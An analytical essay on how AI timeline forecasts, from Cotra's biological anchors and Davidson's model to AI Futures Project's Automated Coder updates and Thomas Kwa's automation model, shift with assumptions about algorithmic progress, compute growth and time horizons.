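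The forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The chance takes only four years to rise from 10% to 50% but 55 years to rise from 50% to 90%, because the model limits both algorithmic progress and the share of the world economy spent on AI. Epoch AI presented these figures as an illustration, not its overall view, and warned that extrapolations like this can overstate the chance of very late dates.

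### What moved the biological anchors forecast

People can now partly check Cotra's 2020 forecast by comparing its growth assumptions with several years of data. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why a forecast with so many good assumptions gave a date in the 2050s that now looks about twenty years too late.

Davidson's model extended Cotra's by including AI's contribution to AI research, and its median forecast was 2043. In a 2025 assessment of the model, John Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gave 2030.

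The date formula gives a similar result. Alexander says AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude of compute away in 2020. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. To move the date ten years earlier while keeping growth at 3.6-fold, Cotra would have had to lower the required compute by a factor of about 300,000.

Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly improve their results on a task that no system can do yet.

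Even the unadjusted rate would have been too low. At about 68% a year, it would have raised total growth from 3.6-fold to roughly 4.7-fold a year and cut the wait from 22 years to 18. Later research found that measured progress varies by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

#### Did the horizon really matter so little?

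Alexander argues that Cotra's choice of horizon length, her version of a difficulty ratio, doesn't matter much. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He adds that the differences between horizons seem small compared with twelve orders of magnitude.

His first point is right about the median, but his second is overstated. Going from Cotra's median short horizon to her median long one multiplies the required compute by a million. Compute would take nearly eleven years to grow that much at the rate she expected, slightly longer than the shift caused by the growth error, and almost six years at the measured rate. The horizon had little effect on the headline date because Cotra gave weight to both short and long horizons. Someone who firmly believed in one or the other would have got a very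 different date.

Cotra's own sensitivity analysis understated how much growth could move the forecast. Her model put less than a 10% chance on timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. An input with a single value adds nothing to the calculated variance, however wrong it is. The difficulty ratio can therefore look dominant simply because the modeller gave a range for difficulty but a single value for growth.

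A reader in the discussion at Astral Codex Ten raised a different objection, that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update listed about five reasons for a shorter timeline, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so the model had other parts she could have changed. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and that most of her other inputs held up well.

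His reply makes deliberate or unconscious adjustment less likely but can't rule it out. If it did happen, recalculating the forecast with one corrected input overstates how much that input mattered. The comparison also tests only the growth assumptions. The revised date of 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but that agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

### The same sensitivity in newer models

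Many newer forecasts use a required time horizon instead of a required amount of compute. The date formula still works if you count doublings instead of factors of ten.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, the lower requirement moves the milestone a little over six months earlier.

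He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away, which would take 59 months at the old rate and 43 at the new one. The faster rate saves 16 months, between two and three times as much as the lower requirement does.

His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who adopted a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. These shifts don't match the simple arithmetic exactly, because their model includes other changes and lets horizons grow faster than exponentially. The estimates have kept changing, and AI Futures Project published another update in August 2026 with more ways to forecast when AI will automate coding.

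Changes in the rate of horizon growth can move the forecast date far more than either of Kokotajlo's revisions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one setting in the AI Futures model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This setting determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effort than the last. METR researcher Thomas Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the setting well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

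Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. It predicts the share of AI research that AI can do, f, from effective compute:

> f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, E_half is the amount needed to automate half the work, and v sets how quickly further compute automates the rest. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that automating 99% of the work takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute as automating half. This multiple is a kind of difficulty ratio between the easier and harder parts of AI research.

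In the model, humans do only the work that AI can't, so their effort on each remaining task grows as f rises. That speeds up research, which improves the software and raises f again. The median date for 99% automation is mid-2032, even though Kwa assumes that growth in compute and research staff slows after 2029.

The forecast date depends most on 1/v and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, while the other inputs have modest effects. With 1/v at 3.6, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 15 million times more effective compute, yet the date moves only to about 2036. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as educated guesses. He thinks the model probably can't be tested against earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.
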